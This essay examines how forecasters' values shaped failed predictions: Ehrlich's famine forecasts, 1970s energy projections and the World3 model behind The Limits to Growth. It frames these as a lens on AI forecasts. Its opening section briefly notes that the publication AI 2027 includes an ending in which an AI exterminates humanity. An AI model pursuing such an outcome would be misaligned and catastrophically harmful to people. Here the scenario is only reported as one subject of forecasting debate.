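# Values and failed predictions, from The Limits to Growth to nuclear power, and what they suggest about AI forecasts

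## What it means for values to shape a forecast

Long-range forecasting means predicting, decades in advance, how many people there will be, how much energy they will use, or how a new technology will affect them. Governments and companies use forecasts to decide what to build, and campaigners use them to argue about what to forbid, so forecasters usually care how things turn out. In the disputes of the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s over population, raw materials and nuclear power, those who wanted growth tended to predict that it would go well, while those who wanted restraint tended to predict disaster without it. Most of the dates in those predictions have passed, so anyone can now check them.

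Forecasts about artificial intelligence have raised the question again. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) disputed *AI 2027*, a 2025 publication with one ending in which an AI exterminates humanity. In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) compared such warnings to the population alarms of fifty years ago. Whether that comparison should worry or reassure anyone depends partly on why the old predictions failed.

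In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich claimed that governments ought to restrain population growth and that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve. These claims are easy to conflate, but the first is a judgment about what would be good, and the second is a prediction that a count of deaths can refute. Neither entails the other. Someone could expect famine and still deny that the state should limit births, or expect food never to run short and still want fewer people, for the sake of quiet or wild land.

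In the population dispute, each side's predictions matched its preferences, though logic did not require them to. Ehrlich argued that nothing would be lost if population control succeeded and then proved unnecessary, so his case for the policy required only that famine be possible. His opponent, the economist Julian Simon (1998), replied in *The Key Values* that this argument revealed what Ehrlich valued, since anyone who values additional lives will count the prevented ones as a loss. Simon expected population growth to raise incomes in the long run, but he wrote that he would favor more people even at a somewhat lower standard of living.

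### Malthusians and cornucopians

Ehrlich belonged to a tradition that began in 1798, when the English clergyman Thomas Robert Malthus published *An Essay on The Principle of Population*. Malthus argued that population, if unchecked, grows geometrically, multiplying by the same factor at each step (1, 2, 4, 8), while food grows only arithmetically, increasing by the same amount (1, 2, 3, 4). After nine steps, the population would be 512 and the food supply 10. He was writing against William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who expected society to keep improving, so the tradition involved a dispute over what to hope for from the start. Later writers applied the argument to limits other than food. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that England's coal would run down, but he did not foresee oil. A Malthusian is someone who holds that growth in population or consumption will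 outrun food and resources.

Growth in a geometrical ratio is now called exponential growth, meaning growth by a constant percentage each year. Dividing 70 by that percentage gives the approximate doubling time in years, because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.7. A quantity doubles in 35 years at 2 percent a year and in about 23 years at 3 percent. Over fifty years, it grows to 2.7 times its starting level at 2 percent and 4.4 times at 3 percent, so two analysts whose assumed rates differ by one percentage point can make very different forecasts.

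A cornucopian holds that invention and markets will keep resources plentiful as population grows. Simon argued that scarcity raises a material's price, which gives people a reason to find new deposits, use less or switch to something else. The methods they invent outlast the shortage, so the material ends up cheaper than before. David R. Henderson's biography at Econlib gives an example of Simon's favorite kind of evidence. Known world reserves of iron were 19 billion metric tons in 1950. Smelters used 11 billion over the next thirty years, which would have left 8 billion if no more had been found, but known reserves in 1980 were 93 billion. The figures show that a reserve estimate is a poor measure of what remains in the ground, because it grows as people search. Simon believed that the search could succeed indefinitely, but the figures do not show this.

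### Forecasts, scenarios and targets

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, so anyone can check it against the outcome. A scenario is a calculation of what would follow from stated assumptions, and its author does not claim that they will hold. *What Can History Teach Us?*, a review of long-term American energy forecasts, draws much the same distinction between what is likely and what is possible (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002).

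Institutions often publish targets, the futures they intend to bring about, as forecasts. Within a month of the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon announced Project Independence with a graph that showed American oil imports falling to zero by 1980. Craig and colleagues report that the graph had little or no analysis behind it, and imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973. The graph showed what Nixon promised to achieve, so it should not be judged as a forecast.

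People are tempted to relabel a projection when its date arrives. An author whose forecast has failed can find an "if" somewhere in the text and call it a scenario, which no outcome can refute if its conditions were not met. An agency can say that it had only set a goal, and that others lacked the will to reach it. After a success, people do the reverse and treat a scenario as a forecast. The physicist Amory Lovins drew his "soft energy path" in the 1970s to argue that a low-energy America was feasible. Total energy use in 2000 came out close to his curve, so people now credit his scenario with accuracy.

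Not all of this is evasion. A single book may contain a forecast, several scenarios and a plea for action, and newspapers leave out the conditions. When an international energy workshop published its report in 1977, the press wrote of looming shortages without distinguishing gaps that markets could gradually close from sudden lines at the gas pump. Some authors blur the line between scenario and forecast from the day they publish. *AI 2027*, in a passage reproduced in Manuel's forum post about it, presented "a scenario that represents our best guess", and a best guess about the future is a forecast. The fair way to label a claim is by what its author said at the time, above all by any dates and probabilities and by whether the author asked people to act as though the outcome were likely.

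### Where values can enter

"Hidden assumptions and value judgments exist in every forecast," Jonathan Koomey said in Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002). They can enter in at least five places: the quantity the forecaster chooses to predict, the inputs, the human responses the forecaster leaves out, the results someone decides to publish, and the choice of whom to ask.

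The choice of which quantity to forecast can settle an argument before any calculation starts. A baby consumes at once but produces only decades later, so every birth lowers average income for years. Simon observed that if the future is discounted at 10 percent a year, a society would maximize income per person by having no more babies. He had argued earlier, in *The Economics of Population Growth*, that whether population growth looks good or bad depends on how much weight one gives the short run. Correct forecasts of incomes in ten years and in a hundred years may therefore support opposite policies.

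When the evidence allows a range for an input, forecasters' preferences can influence which figure they choose. According to Craig and colleagues, the US Atomic Energy Commission designed a 1962 report to sell nuclear plants, and the report combined past growth in electricity use with optimistic projections of nuclear costs.

When a model leaves out how people change their behavior as prices rise, the omission is harder to spot, because nothing on the page looks wrong. This omission has served both Malthusians and the industry that builds power stations. If a modeler gives the world a fixed stock of fuel and allows no substitution, the fuel must run out, as a Malthusian would expect. A model that ties energy use rigidly to national income, with no allowance for energy saving, implies that a country must keep building power stations as its income grows.

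Choosing which forecasts to publicize can mislead the public even when no forecaster has skewed a result. In April 1977 the CIA completed a classified study of world energy that happened to support President Carter's energy plan. The government quickly declassified most of it and publicized it heavily. The analysts, who had no idea it would be used this way, were astonished. Authors also select among their own calculations. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that they did so with World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. According to the paper, every scenario in the set that keeps growth, whether capitalist or socialist, leads to collapse, and this design ranks kinds of society.

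The best evidence of how much it matters which experts are asked comes from a survey of nearly 200 American energy experts by Martin Greenberger and colleagues. They sorted the experts by attitude into "traditionalists", who favored growth and nuclear power, and "reformists", who favored conservation and renewables, and asked both groups to grade energy studies of the 1970s from A to E. For analytical quality, the traditionalists gave Lovins's soft path an E and the reformists gave it an A−. The traditionalists gave a Ford Foundation study that urged conservation a D, and the reformists gave it an A−. If a minister had convened a panel from either group, the choice of group would have largely determined the panel's verdict, though not entirely, since both groups gave an A to a later study by Ford and the research institute Resources for the Future.

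Craig and colleagues add that analysts share some values so widely that they put them into a report without knowing it. They propose having several groups with different outlooks do the work independently.

### Value distortion and correlation

Values can influence a forecast without making it wrong. Value distortion is the part of a forecast's error that would disappear if the forecaster had the same evidence but wanted something else. Suppose an agency eager to build power stations predicts demand of 200 units, and demand turns out to be 100. If the same staff, with the same data but no wish to build, would have predicted 170, then value distortion accounts for 30 units of the error. The other 70 came from something else, perhaps an oil crisis that the model didn't include.

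We can observe that people who want restraint tend to predict shortage and people who want growth tend to predict plenty, but we can't observe the 170. Greenberger's grades show a correlation of this kind, which is consistent with people's wishes having biased their judgment, but also with other explanations.

Evidence can also shape values. Simon began his career as a pessimist about population growth but changed his mind after reading *Scarcity and Growth* (1963). The book, by Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse, showed that the cost of a unit of mineral output had fallen rapidly between 1890 and 1957. If that account is right, at least part of Simon's enthusiasm for a larger population came after the evidence, and a critic who explains his forecasts by his enthusiasm has the order backwards.

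A third factor, such as a person's training, can also produce both the value and the forecast. Ehrlich studied butterfly populations before he turned to human ones, whereas Simon trained in business economics. Ehrlich's training may well have taught him to see, and to fear, a population pressing on its habitat, while Simon's taught him to see a market responding to a price. Something similar may contribute to the disagreement between AI insiders and economists over how much AI will change the economy. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stay far apart even with incentives to find common ground, and suggests that the cause may lie in their starting beliefs rather than in what they think about AI.

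A forecaster's wishes can match a mistaken prediction without having distorted it, so it helps to know, for instance, whether people with the opposite wishes made the same mistake.

### Scoring a forecast

The size of an error is the simplest thing to measure. Craig and colleagues collected forecasts of American energy use in the year 2000, when the country in fact used about 103 exajoules (an exajoule is a million trillion joules). Four of them look like this:

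| Forecast for 2000 | Published | Predicted (exajoules) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium projection | 1963 | 141 | 37% too high |
| Dupree and West, US government | 1972 | 201 | 95% too high |
| Dupree, revised after the oil embargo | 1975 | 172 | 67% too high |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | 63% too high |

Much of the error in the 1972 forecast came from its growth rate. Dupree and West assumed growth of 3.6 percent a year, which means doubling about every 19 years. Actual growth was a little over 1 percent a year, which means doubling about every 60 years.

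The direction of a forecast's error matters as well as its size. All four forecasts were too high, as were nearly all the others of the 1970s. If values distorted a forecast, the error would lean toward what the forecaster wanted, but a surprise that caught everyone would produce such errors too.

How accurate a forecast looks can depend on when it is checked. The 1963 study's forecast of energy use was about right for 1980, but only by luck. Actual growth was faster than predicted until the embargo and slower afterwards, and the two errors cancelled. Anyone who checked only in 1980 would have judged the forecast a great success. A prediction with no date can't be tested this way, because its author can always say it needs more time.

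Another test of a forecast is its mechanism, meaning whether things happened for the reason the forecaster gave. Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices for 2000 that were close to the real ones and still overshot by 63 percent, so their mistake was in how they expected people and technology to respond. Lovins got the total nearly right, but his curve was falling by 2000 while actual use was rising, and his scenario had no nuclear power left by then, although American reactors were still running. He deserves credit for seeing how much energy the economy could save, but not for his forecast of the supply.

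Craig and colleagues call a forecast successful if, among other things, it helps planners or influences the public. They would not put accuracy first. Theirs is a reasonable test of usefulness, but a sales document can pass it. Optimism of the kind in the 1962 nuclear report, for example, led utilities to subsidize early orders for reactors. Influence and accuracy should therefore be judged separately, but Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003) complain in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* that forecasters rarely go back to examine their old work.

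Influence also makes forecasts harder to score. A self-defeating forecast is a warning that fails because people acted on it, so the failure is to the forecaster's credit. Any forecaster whose warning failed can claim this, so the defense needs evidence that people did enough to prevent the harm and did it because of the warning. Americans did cut the growth of their energy use after 1973, but the embargo and high prices gave them reason enough even without a forecast. A forecaster who said that disaster would come whatever anyone did cannot use this defense.

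A forecast can also help make itself come true, though this gets less attention. In the 1970s the California Energy Commission correctly predicted that growth in electricity demand would slow, partly because nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning. Lawmakers then used its analysis in state and federal efficiency laws, which lowered demand further.

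## Predictions of mass famine in the 1960s and 1970s

The monsoon failed over much of India in 1965 and again in 1966. The United States shipped nine million tons of wheat there in 1966, a quarter of its crop. World food production did not grow that year, while the population grew by some 70 million. Several American writers took this as the beginning of a general famine, and two of their books gave dates for it.

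In *Famine, 1975!* (1967), the plant pathologist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, expected that from 1975 the United States would no longer have enough grain for every country that needed it. Paul Ehrlich went further a year later in *The Population Bomb*, which began, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. The book sold more than two million copies, according to The Conversation, and Ehrlich appeared over 20 times on *The Tonight Show*.

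### Flat statements and scenarios

Ehrlich forecast famine unconditionally in his prologue, but he was less certain in the chapter on food, where he wrote that the size of future harvests was open to debate. If the optimists were right, the present level of misery would last perhaps two more decades, and if the pessimists were right, massive famines would come possibly in the early 1970s and certainly by the early 1980s. He thought the evidence favored the pessimists and concluded that "we should plan on the assumption that they are correct". Someone could follow that advice as a precaution while thinking famine unlikely.

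Ehrlich's most testable claims concerned India, and he took them from experts. Raymond Ewell did not see how the country could feed another 200 million people by 1980. Louis Bean gave two-to-one odds that its grain harvest would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years. Madan Kaul, an Indian diplomat, hoped for self-sufficiency by 1971. Ehrlich called this a fantasy and wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient by then, "if ever".

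The book also contains three scenarios, which Ehrlich labeled "just possibilities, not predictions". In one, fallout from a war with China kills more than 100 million Americans. In another, nuclear war in 1980 makes the northern two-thirds of the Earth uninhabitable. In the third, which he presented as the optimistic one, perhaps half a billion people starve before the "die-back" ends around 1985. It would be unfair to score the scenarios as forecasts, but Ehrlich did make a forecast when he added that they described the kinds of disasters that would occur in the coming "famine decades". He also challenged readers to write a more optimistic scenario than the third, and the 1970s and 1980s turned out far better than that scenario.

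Critics have sometimes confused Ehrlich's scenarios with his forecasts. Retro Report lists among his forecasts that 65 million Americans would starve, but the number comes from a 1970 piece in *The Progressive* that he wrote as an imaginary look back from the year 2000, so it belongs with the scenarios. Another of Retro Report's examples is harder to excuse, because Ehrlich attached no conditions when he warned, also in 1970, that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come".

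The predicted dates soon changed. In the revised edition of 1971, Ehrlich spread the hundreds of millions of deaths over "the 1970s and 1980s". He also raised his figure for current starvation from at least 3.5 million people in 1968 to at least ten million a year in the 1970s. Paddock and Paddock (1976) reissued their book as *Time of famines*, with no year in the title.

### What they asked governments to do

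The Paddocks wanted the United States to allocate food aid by triage, the system in which army doctors who are short of supplies treat only the wounded whom treatment would save, and not those who will die or recover anyway. According to S. D. S. in *Book Review* (October 1968), the Paddocks considered India, Haiti and Egypt hopeless and would have given them nothing, thought Libya and Gambia could manage alone, and recommended sending food to Tunisia and Pakistan. They thought the famines could be "the catalyst for a period of American greatness", which suggests that they felt some hope as well as dread.

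Ehrlich thought some form of this plan was the only rational choice. He wanted population control everywhere, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". In America he would have begun with taxes. Each of a couple's first two children would add $600 to their taxable income and each later child $1,200, so parents who earned $25,000 and had ten children would pay tax on $35,800. He also proposed luxury taxes on cribs and diapers, lotteries for the childless, and a federal department with the power to establish a "reasonable population size". He considered putting sterilants in the water supply, but noted that nobody had developed any and that society would probably dissolve before a government used them.

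Triage undermines his argument that nothing would be lost if he were wrong. If Washington had cut off food to India because of a mistaken forecast, Indians would have starved. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, rejected triage in 1975, as well as the related comparison of rich countries to a full lifeboat. He called that comparison "morally repulsive and technically wrong", according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. "The lifeboat is not full," he said, because the countries in need could still grow more food. McNamara's moral objection was a value judgment, but his technical objection was a forecast, which proved correct.

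### What happened

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | Famines killed roughly 3 to 4 million people |
| The world death rate rises substantially | It fell from about 13 per 1,000 people in the late 1960s to under 11 by 1980 and under 9 by 2000 |
| India's grain harvest probably stays between 88 and 96 million tons for two or three years | 94 million tons in 1968–69, 99.5 million in 1969–70 and 108 million in 1970–71 |
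| India cannot feed 200 million more people by 1980 | India added about 180 million people, harvested about 130 million tons in 1980–81 and imported almost no grain |

Famine deaths are hard to count, because war and disease accompanied most of the decade's famines, including those in Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia. Still, no reasonable estimate comes near hundreds of millions. The worst famine of the century ended before either book appeared. It killed at least 15 million people in China between 1959 and 1961, mainly because of Mao's policies.

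Food supply per person rose from roughly 2,300 calories a day in the late 1960s to about 2,700 in 2000. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) notes that the predicted large famines did not happen. But an encyclopedia article on *The Population Bomb* cites a UN count of 925 million undernourished people in 2010. The undernourished share of the population in developing countries had fallen from 33 to 16 percent since about 1970, but the population had more than doubled, so the number of hungry people had hardly changed.

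The forecast would have seemed more accurate in the mid-1970s than it does now. Time magazine reported famine in Ethiopia and across the Sahel, and said India was one poor harvest away from massive hunger. Time's *Special Section* reported that death rates were rising again in ten sub-Saharan countries and in parts of Central America and rural India. These reversals were real but too local to stop the world death rate from falling.

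### The population forecasts were about right

The famine forecasts failed even though population projections from the period were fairly accurate. The United Nations' medium projection for the year 2000 was 6.13 billion in 1963 and 6.49 billion in 1968. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the first projection was almost exact and the second was about 6 percent too high. Ehrlich's doubling time of 37 years also gives a close estimate, since 3.5 billion people growing at that rate from 1968 would have become about 6.4 billion by 2000.

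Population is easier to project over thirty years than most things. Many of the people who would have children in that time were already alive in 1968, and errors for one region tend to offset errors for another.

The UN projections work as a control because the demographers used much the same statistics as Ehrlich but assumed that death rates would keep falling. If hundreds of millions had starved, the population in 2000 would have been well below the medium projection. To predict famine from population growth, Ehrlich also had to assume that farmers could not raise their harvests as fast as the population grew. But they did, on roughly the same area of grain land.

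### New seeds, fertilizer and water

Traditional wheat is tall. If a farmer gives it a lot of nitrogen fertilizer, it grows heavy heads, the stalks fall over, and much of the grain is lost. Norman Borlaug and his colleagues in Mexico crossed it with short varieties of Japanese descent. The resulting plants had short, stiff stalks and put more of their growth into grain, so farmers could use more fertilizer and harvest more grain. Breeders at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines did something similar for rice and released the variety IR8 in 1966. Many of the new varieties also ripened early, which let farmers with irrigation grow two or three crops a year on the same field. The combination of new seeds, fertilizer and water later became known as the Green Revolution, and none of the three would have achieved nearly as much alone.

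Ehrlich knew about the new grains and called them the program with the "highest potential for reducing the scale of the coming famines". He reported that better rice might raise yields in poor countries from at most 1,500 pounds an acre toward the 4,000 to 6,000 pounds typical of rich countries. He also quoted Lester Brown, an American agricultural official, who estimated that farmers had planted the new varieties on 16 million acres in 1967–68 and might double that within a year.

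Ehrlich then discounted the evidence. Irrigated land and farm credit were scarce, and nobody knew how well the new varieties would resist pests. These doubts were sensible, and Brown shared some of them. But Ehrlich concluded that it would be wise to accept the more pessimistic estimates until the new varieties had "accomplish[ed] their revolution". A planner who fears famine has good reason to use a low estimate for safety, but such an estimate is no longer a best guess, and Ehrlich presented the result as a prediction.

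Ehrlich's preferences cannot explain the whole error, since Ewell and Bean were pessimistic too. Even Borlaug, accepting the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, said only that the new methods could provide enough food for about three decades. In his revised edition, Ehrlich wrote that they could do so for "only a decade or two" at best, and more than five decades have now passed.

He also misjudged birth rates. In 1968 he accepted that Taiwan and Korea were going through the demographic transition, the shift from rapid to slow population growth that had accompanied industrialization in Europe. But he thought it foolish to count on the same elsewhere, and in 1971 he saw "no sign" of it in most poor countries. Births per woman in developing countries then fell from about six in the early 1970s to 2.9 in 2008, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to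 overpopulation*. Larger harvests explain why the predicted famines did not happen in the 1970s. The fall in births did little to prevent famine in that decade, because the children not born would still have been too young to eat much, but it helps explain why the famines did not happen later.

### Ehrlich's defense

Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had helped write the book, reassessed it in *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009). They admitted that its scenarios were "way off, especially in their timing", but maintained that people in 1968 should have been thinking about such dangers. They explained that the Green Revolution had raised food production faster than many agricultural experts thought likely. They also estimated that perhaps 300 million people had died of hunger and hunger-related disease since 1968.

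That is a terrible number, if it is right, but it does not make the forecast correct. It averages about 7.5 million deaths a year over forty years, fewer than the ten million Ehrlich gave in 1971 as a minimum. Most such deaths come from chronic malnutrition, which was already killing millions when he wrote, but he had forecast an increase large enough to raise the world death rate.

The Ehrlichs also credited the book with calling attention to population, which it did. The dates are evidence against a stronger defense, that the forecast failed because people heeded it. When *The Population Bomb* was first printed in May 1968, Borlaug had been breeding wheat in Mexico for over twenty years, and India had imported 18,000 tons of his seed. William Gaud, who ran the American aid agency, had named the "Green Revolution" in a speech that March. India had had an official birth control program since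 1951, and families were already getting smaller in Taiwan and South Korea. When Ehrlich later explained the fall in birth rates to the Christian Science Monitor, he listed education, jobs for women, contraceptives and the rising cost of children.

The book may have helped win money for later birth control programs, but earlier warnings about hunger deserve more credit for the harvests that helped prevent it. The Nation's *Where Hunger Goes*, a review of Nick Cullather's history of the Green Revolution, describes how American officials came to rely on new farming methods to keep the balance of power in Asia in their favor. Ehrlich's opening remark that famine would come despite any crash programs also rules out the defense that his warning prevented it.

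### India's sterilization campaign

In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency and suspended civil liberties. Demsas (2026) recounts in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that the Indian government sterilized more than eight million people in 1976–77, and that officials sometimes withheld ration cards from those who refused. A commission of inquiry later recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. Voters voted Gandhi out in March 1977, partly in anger at the sterilization campaign.

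Ehrlich had called for something very similar. An Indian official, Sripati Chandrasekhar, had suggested sterilizing every man with three or more children. Ehrlich wrote that the U.S. government should have pressed India to go ahead and should have sent doctors, helicopters and surgical instruments. He acknowledged that this might be coercion, but called it "coercion in a good cause."

This does not show that the book caused the campaign. Ehrlich took the proposal from discussions already under way in Delhi. Foreign donors had pressed India for years to lower its birth rate, and the emergency gave officials the power to use force. Ehrlich did help spread a belief that made force look merciful, because people who expect hundreds of millions of deaths can justify extreme measures to prevent them. The force was also unnecessary, since birth rates fell steeply in Brazil and Thailand with little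 or no compulsion.

### The argument after his death

Ehrlich died on March 13, 2026, at 93. Mongabay (2026) called his famine forecasts "too stark" but credited his research on extinction and the breakup of habitats. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, stressed his belief that scientists had a responsibility to speak out.

On November 18 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a tribute that called Ehrlich a "visionary". Demsas replied on December 3 that the tribute gave *The Population Bomb* a single paragraph, which mentioned critics' objections to the book's tone and its "failed predictions" (the quotation marks are the tribute's). She argued that if the journal was going to call Ehrlich a visionary, it should have explained his vision, which included helicopters for a sterilization campaign.

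Demsas has the stronger case on this point. The predictions failed by any ordinary standard, and a scientific journal had no reason to distance itself from the words. But "wrong about everything" is an overstatement, since Ehrlich's population arithmetic was close and much of his ecology has lasted. The subtitle, about how many billions of people someone must "wish dead" before a eulogy mentions it, is even less accurate. Ehrlich expected people to die, which is different from wishing them dead, and he hoped that the population would shrink to two billion or fewer through lower birth rates. His support for triage does show that he would have let people starve if he thought they were beyond saving, and critics can fairly hold that against him.

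## The Limits to Growth and its computer model

Ehrlich argued in prose, so his readers could not easily tell how much of the famine he predicted came from his figures and how much from his doubts about farmers. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) concluded in *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) that if growth continued unchanged, it would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that population and industry would then probably fall suddenly. The team used a computer model, World3, in which every assumption was written as an equation. Critics with a large enough computer could change an assumption, run the model again and see whether the sudden fall still occurred.

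The project began with the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, scientists and officials that first met in 1968. In 1970 the group heard from Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had applied the theory of automatic control to companies and cities. According to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), Forrester sketched a model of the world on the flight home. The sketch became World2, which he published in *World Dynamics* in 1971. His former student Dennis Meadows led the team that built the larger World3, and their book, *The Limits to Growth*, sold 10 million copies.

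### Stocks, flows and delays

Forrester's method, system dynamics, represents the world as tanks and pipes. Each tank holds a stock of something, such as people or factories, and valves control how fast it fills and drains. At each time step the computer calculates:

new level = old level + length of step × (inflow − outflow)

For population, the inflow is births and the outflow is deaths. The new level affects the next step's flows, since more people have more babies. World3 has about 150 equations, of which 12 set levels and 21 set flows. The rest describe how one thing influences another. They need more than 400 constants and starting values, many of them very uncertain.

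The model's five main quantities are population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Each is a figure for the whole world. The model combines all ores and fuels into one stock, and all long-lived pollutants into another.

Two feedback loops produce growth in the model. More people have more children, who later have children of their own, and factories make the machines for more factories. Population and industry would both grow exponentially if other loops didn't oppose them. When food per person falls, more people die. Pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests. As resources run down, extracting them takes more capital. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) puts this at 5 percent of industrial capital until nearly half the stock has gone, and 60 percent when only a quarter is left.

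These brakes act late. A baby takes about fifteen years to grow old enough to have children, and parents may take a generation to adapt the size of their families to a richer society. To show the delay in pollution, the MIT team modeled a gradual end to the use of the pesticide DDT between 1970 and 2000. The amount of DDT in fish kept rising for more than ten years after spraying began to fall, and returned to its 1970 level only in 1995. Growth could level off smoothly if the brakes acted immediately, but when they act late, population and industry can pass the level that the planet can support and then fall, which The Limits to Growth called "overshoot and collapse".

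### The standard run and its variations

For the standard run, the team assumed that people would keep behaving much as they had since 1900, and that the world had enough resources in 1970 to last 250 years at that year's rate of use. The run roughly matches history up to 1970, when 95 percent of the original resources remain.

Industry then keeps growing, and richer people each use more, so the stock shrinks faster every year. Once about half of it has gone, extraction starts to take capital that would have built factories. Eventually, investment cannot replace the machines that wear out, and industrial output falls. Farms run short of fertilizer and hospitals of supplies. The population keeps growing for a while because many young people are reaching childbearing age, and then the death rate climbs. Turner places the collapse around the middle of the twenty-first century. The Limits to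 Growth leaves the vertical scales off its graph and says that the exact timing is not meaningful.

The world might, of course, have more resources than they assumed, or better technology. They tested this by adding one improvement after another:

| Change to the model | What ends growth before 2100 |
|---|---|
| None (standard run) | Resource depletion |
| Double the resources | Pollution |
| Also cut resource use per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
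| Also cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter | Food shortage, as farmland runs out |
| Also double farm yields | Pollution |
| Also give everyone perfect birth control | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution together |

In each run, removing one limit let growth continue until it met another.

The team then tried limiting growth itself. When population alone stopped growing, industry expanded until it had used up the resources. When industrial capital stopped growing too, there was no sudden collapse, but shortages eventually reduced output. The model became stable only when the team combined both limits with recycling, pollution control and better care of the soil. In that run, average income settled at about $1,800 a year, three times the world average at the time and half the American average. A milder version relied on couples wanting two children. When the team delayed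 its policies from 1975 to 2000, the model world used as much of its resources in those 25 years as it would otherwise have used in 125.

### How long the reserves would last

The book's best-known numbers come from a table of 19 minerals and fuels, not from World3. The usual way to estimate how long reserves will last is to divide them by current annual use, which gives s, the years of supply at constant use. Meadows and colleagues thought this misleading, because use was growing. If use grows at a constant rate r, total use over t years is the first year's use multiplied by (e^(rt) − 1)/r. The reserves run out when this total equals s times the first year's use, which happens when

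t = ln(r·s + 1)/r

For chromium, s is 420 and r is 0.026, so r·s + 1 is 11.92. The natural logarithm of 11.92 is about 2.48, and dividing by 0.026 gives a t of 95 years. With five times the reserves, s rises to 2,100, but t rises only to 154 years.

| | Years at constant use | Yearly growth in use | Years at growing use | Years with five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 420 | 2.6% | 95 (to 2065) | 154 (to 2124) |
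| Copper | 36 | 4.6% | 21 (to 1991) | 48 (to 2018) |
| Petroleum | 31 | 3.9% | 20 (to 1990) | 50 (to 2020) |
| Gold | 11 | 4.1% | 9 (to 1979) | 29 (to 1999) |

The arithmetic is correct, and *The Limits to Growth* had a point. If use grows at a steady rate, doubling the reserves can never make them last longer by more than the time it takes use to double, which for chromium is 27 years.

However, the formula has no term for price, discovery, recycling or substitution. It treats reserves as fixed, although Simon's figures for iron show how much they can grow as people search for more. It also treats the growth rate, r, as fixed, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the use of chromium grew by 1 percent a year, the known reserves would last 165 years, which is longer than reserves five times as large would last if use grew by 2.6 percent a year.

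None of these materials has run out. Since 1970 the world has extracted far more copper and oil than the table listed as known reserves, and copper mining has grown by about 2.5 percent a year rather than 4.6 percent. Turner complains that critics quote the shorter lifetimes and ignore the column for fivefold reserves. He is right that this is selective, but eight of the 19 dates in that column have also passed.

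The Limits to Growth acknowledges that the formula is too simple and follows it with a model of a metal like chromium that includes prices, ore grades, better mining methods and substitution. In this model, the price stays low for decades, while mining technology makes up for the poorer ore, and then rises steeply. Users switch to other metals, and mining practically stops after 125 years, with 5 percent of the metal still in the ground. Doubling the reserves extends this to 145 years. So the book does not ignore prices, but it still assumes a fixed stock and a demand that grows until high prices stop it.

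### The critics rerun the models

In *World Dynamics: A Note*, published in Science in 1972, Robert Boyd added technology to Forrester's World2 model as another stock. It grew over time, made resources go further, reduced pollution and raised harvests. The collapse disappeared, and people ended up with a high standard of living. Boyd used this result to argue that the model could not settle the argument between Malthusians and technological optimists, because each side could get its own answer by supplying its own assumptions. He did not mean the result as a forecast.

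In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus published a longer attack on World2, *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*. He objected that Forrester had not estimated the model's relationships from evidence, and that its population equation conflicted with the tendency of richer countries to have lower birth rates. When he changed that equation and allowed for technical progress and substitution, living standards in the model could keep rising. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had misread the equation, which described the effect of wealth with everything else held constant, whereas food, crowding and health had also changed in his data.

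Bardi, who defends *The Limits to Growth*, reads Nordhaus's attack as applying to that book too. Nordhaus's criticism about population does not apply well to the book, because birth rates in World3 fall as incomes rise, but his criticism about technology applies better.

A group at the University of Sussex tested World3 in *Models of Doom* (1973). When they let technology improve continually, rather than once as the MIT team had, the collapse was postponed indefinitely. Craig and colleagues agree that adding innovation and substitution removed the model's tendency to collapse.

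A simplified calculation shows why continual improvement matters so much. Suppose output grows by 3 percent a year and resources would last 250 years at constant use, as in the standard run.

| Improvement in resource use per unit of output | How long the resources last |
|---|---|
| None | 71 years |
| A single cut to one quarter | 114 years |
| A fall of 2 percent every year | About 125 years |
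| A fall of 4 percent every year | Forever |

In the last case total use shrinks by about 1 percent a year, so all future use adds up to only about 100 years' worth at the present rate. The outcome therefore depends on whether efficiency can improve as fast as output grows, and for how long. The record since 1972 is mixed. Companies have found new reserves of many minerals faster than people have used the old ones, but Turner points out that carbon emissions grew exponentially for more than a century, even though the economy emitted less carbon per unit of output almost every year.

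The MIT team had described sensitivity tests, in which they reran the model with different inputs to see how much its results depended on them. Changing the constants moved the date of the collapse but did not prevent it, so the team concluded that the structure of the feedback loops mattered more than the exact numbers. This was true, but it did not answer critics who rejected the structure.

Donella Meadows and her colleagues answered the Sussex group in the same volume. They thought their critics expected too much of technology, which in their view always took time and money. They also traced the dispute to two views of humanity, one in which human intelligence frees people from natural limits and another in which people face the same limits as any other species. For their 1992 update, they changed the model so that technology improved in response to problems such as high pollution. American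 Scientist describes the changes as subtle and notes that the conclusions stayed the same.

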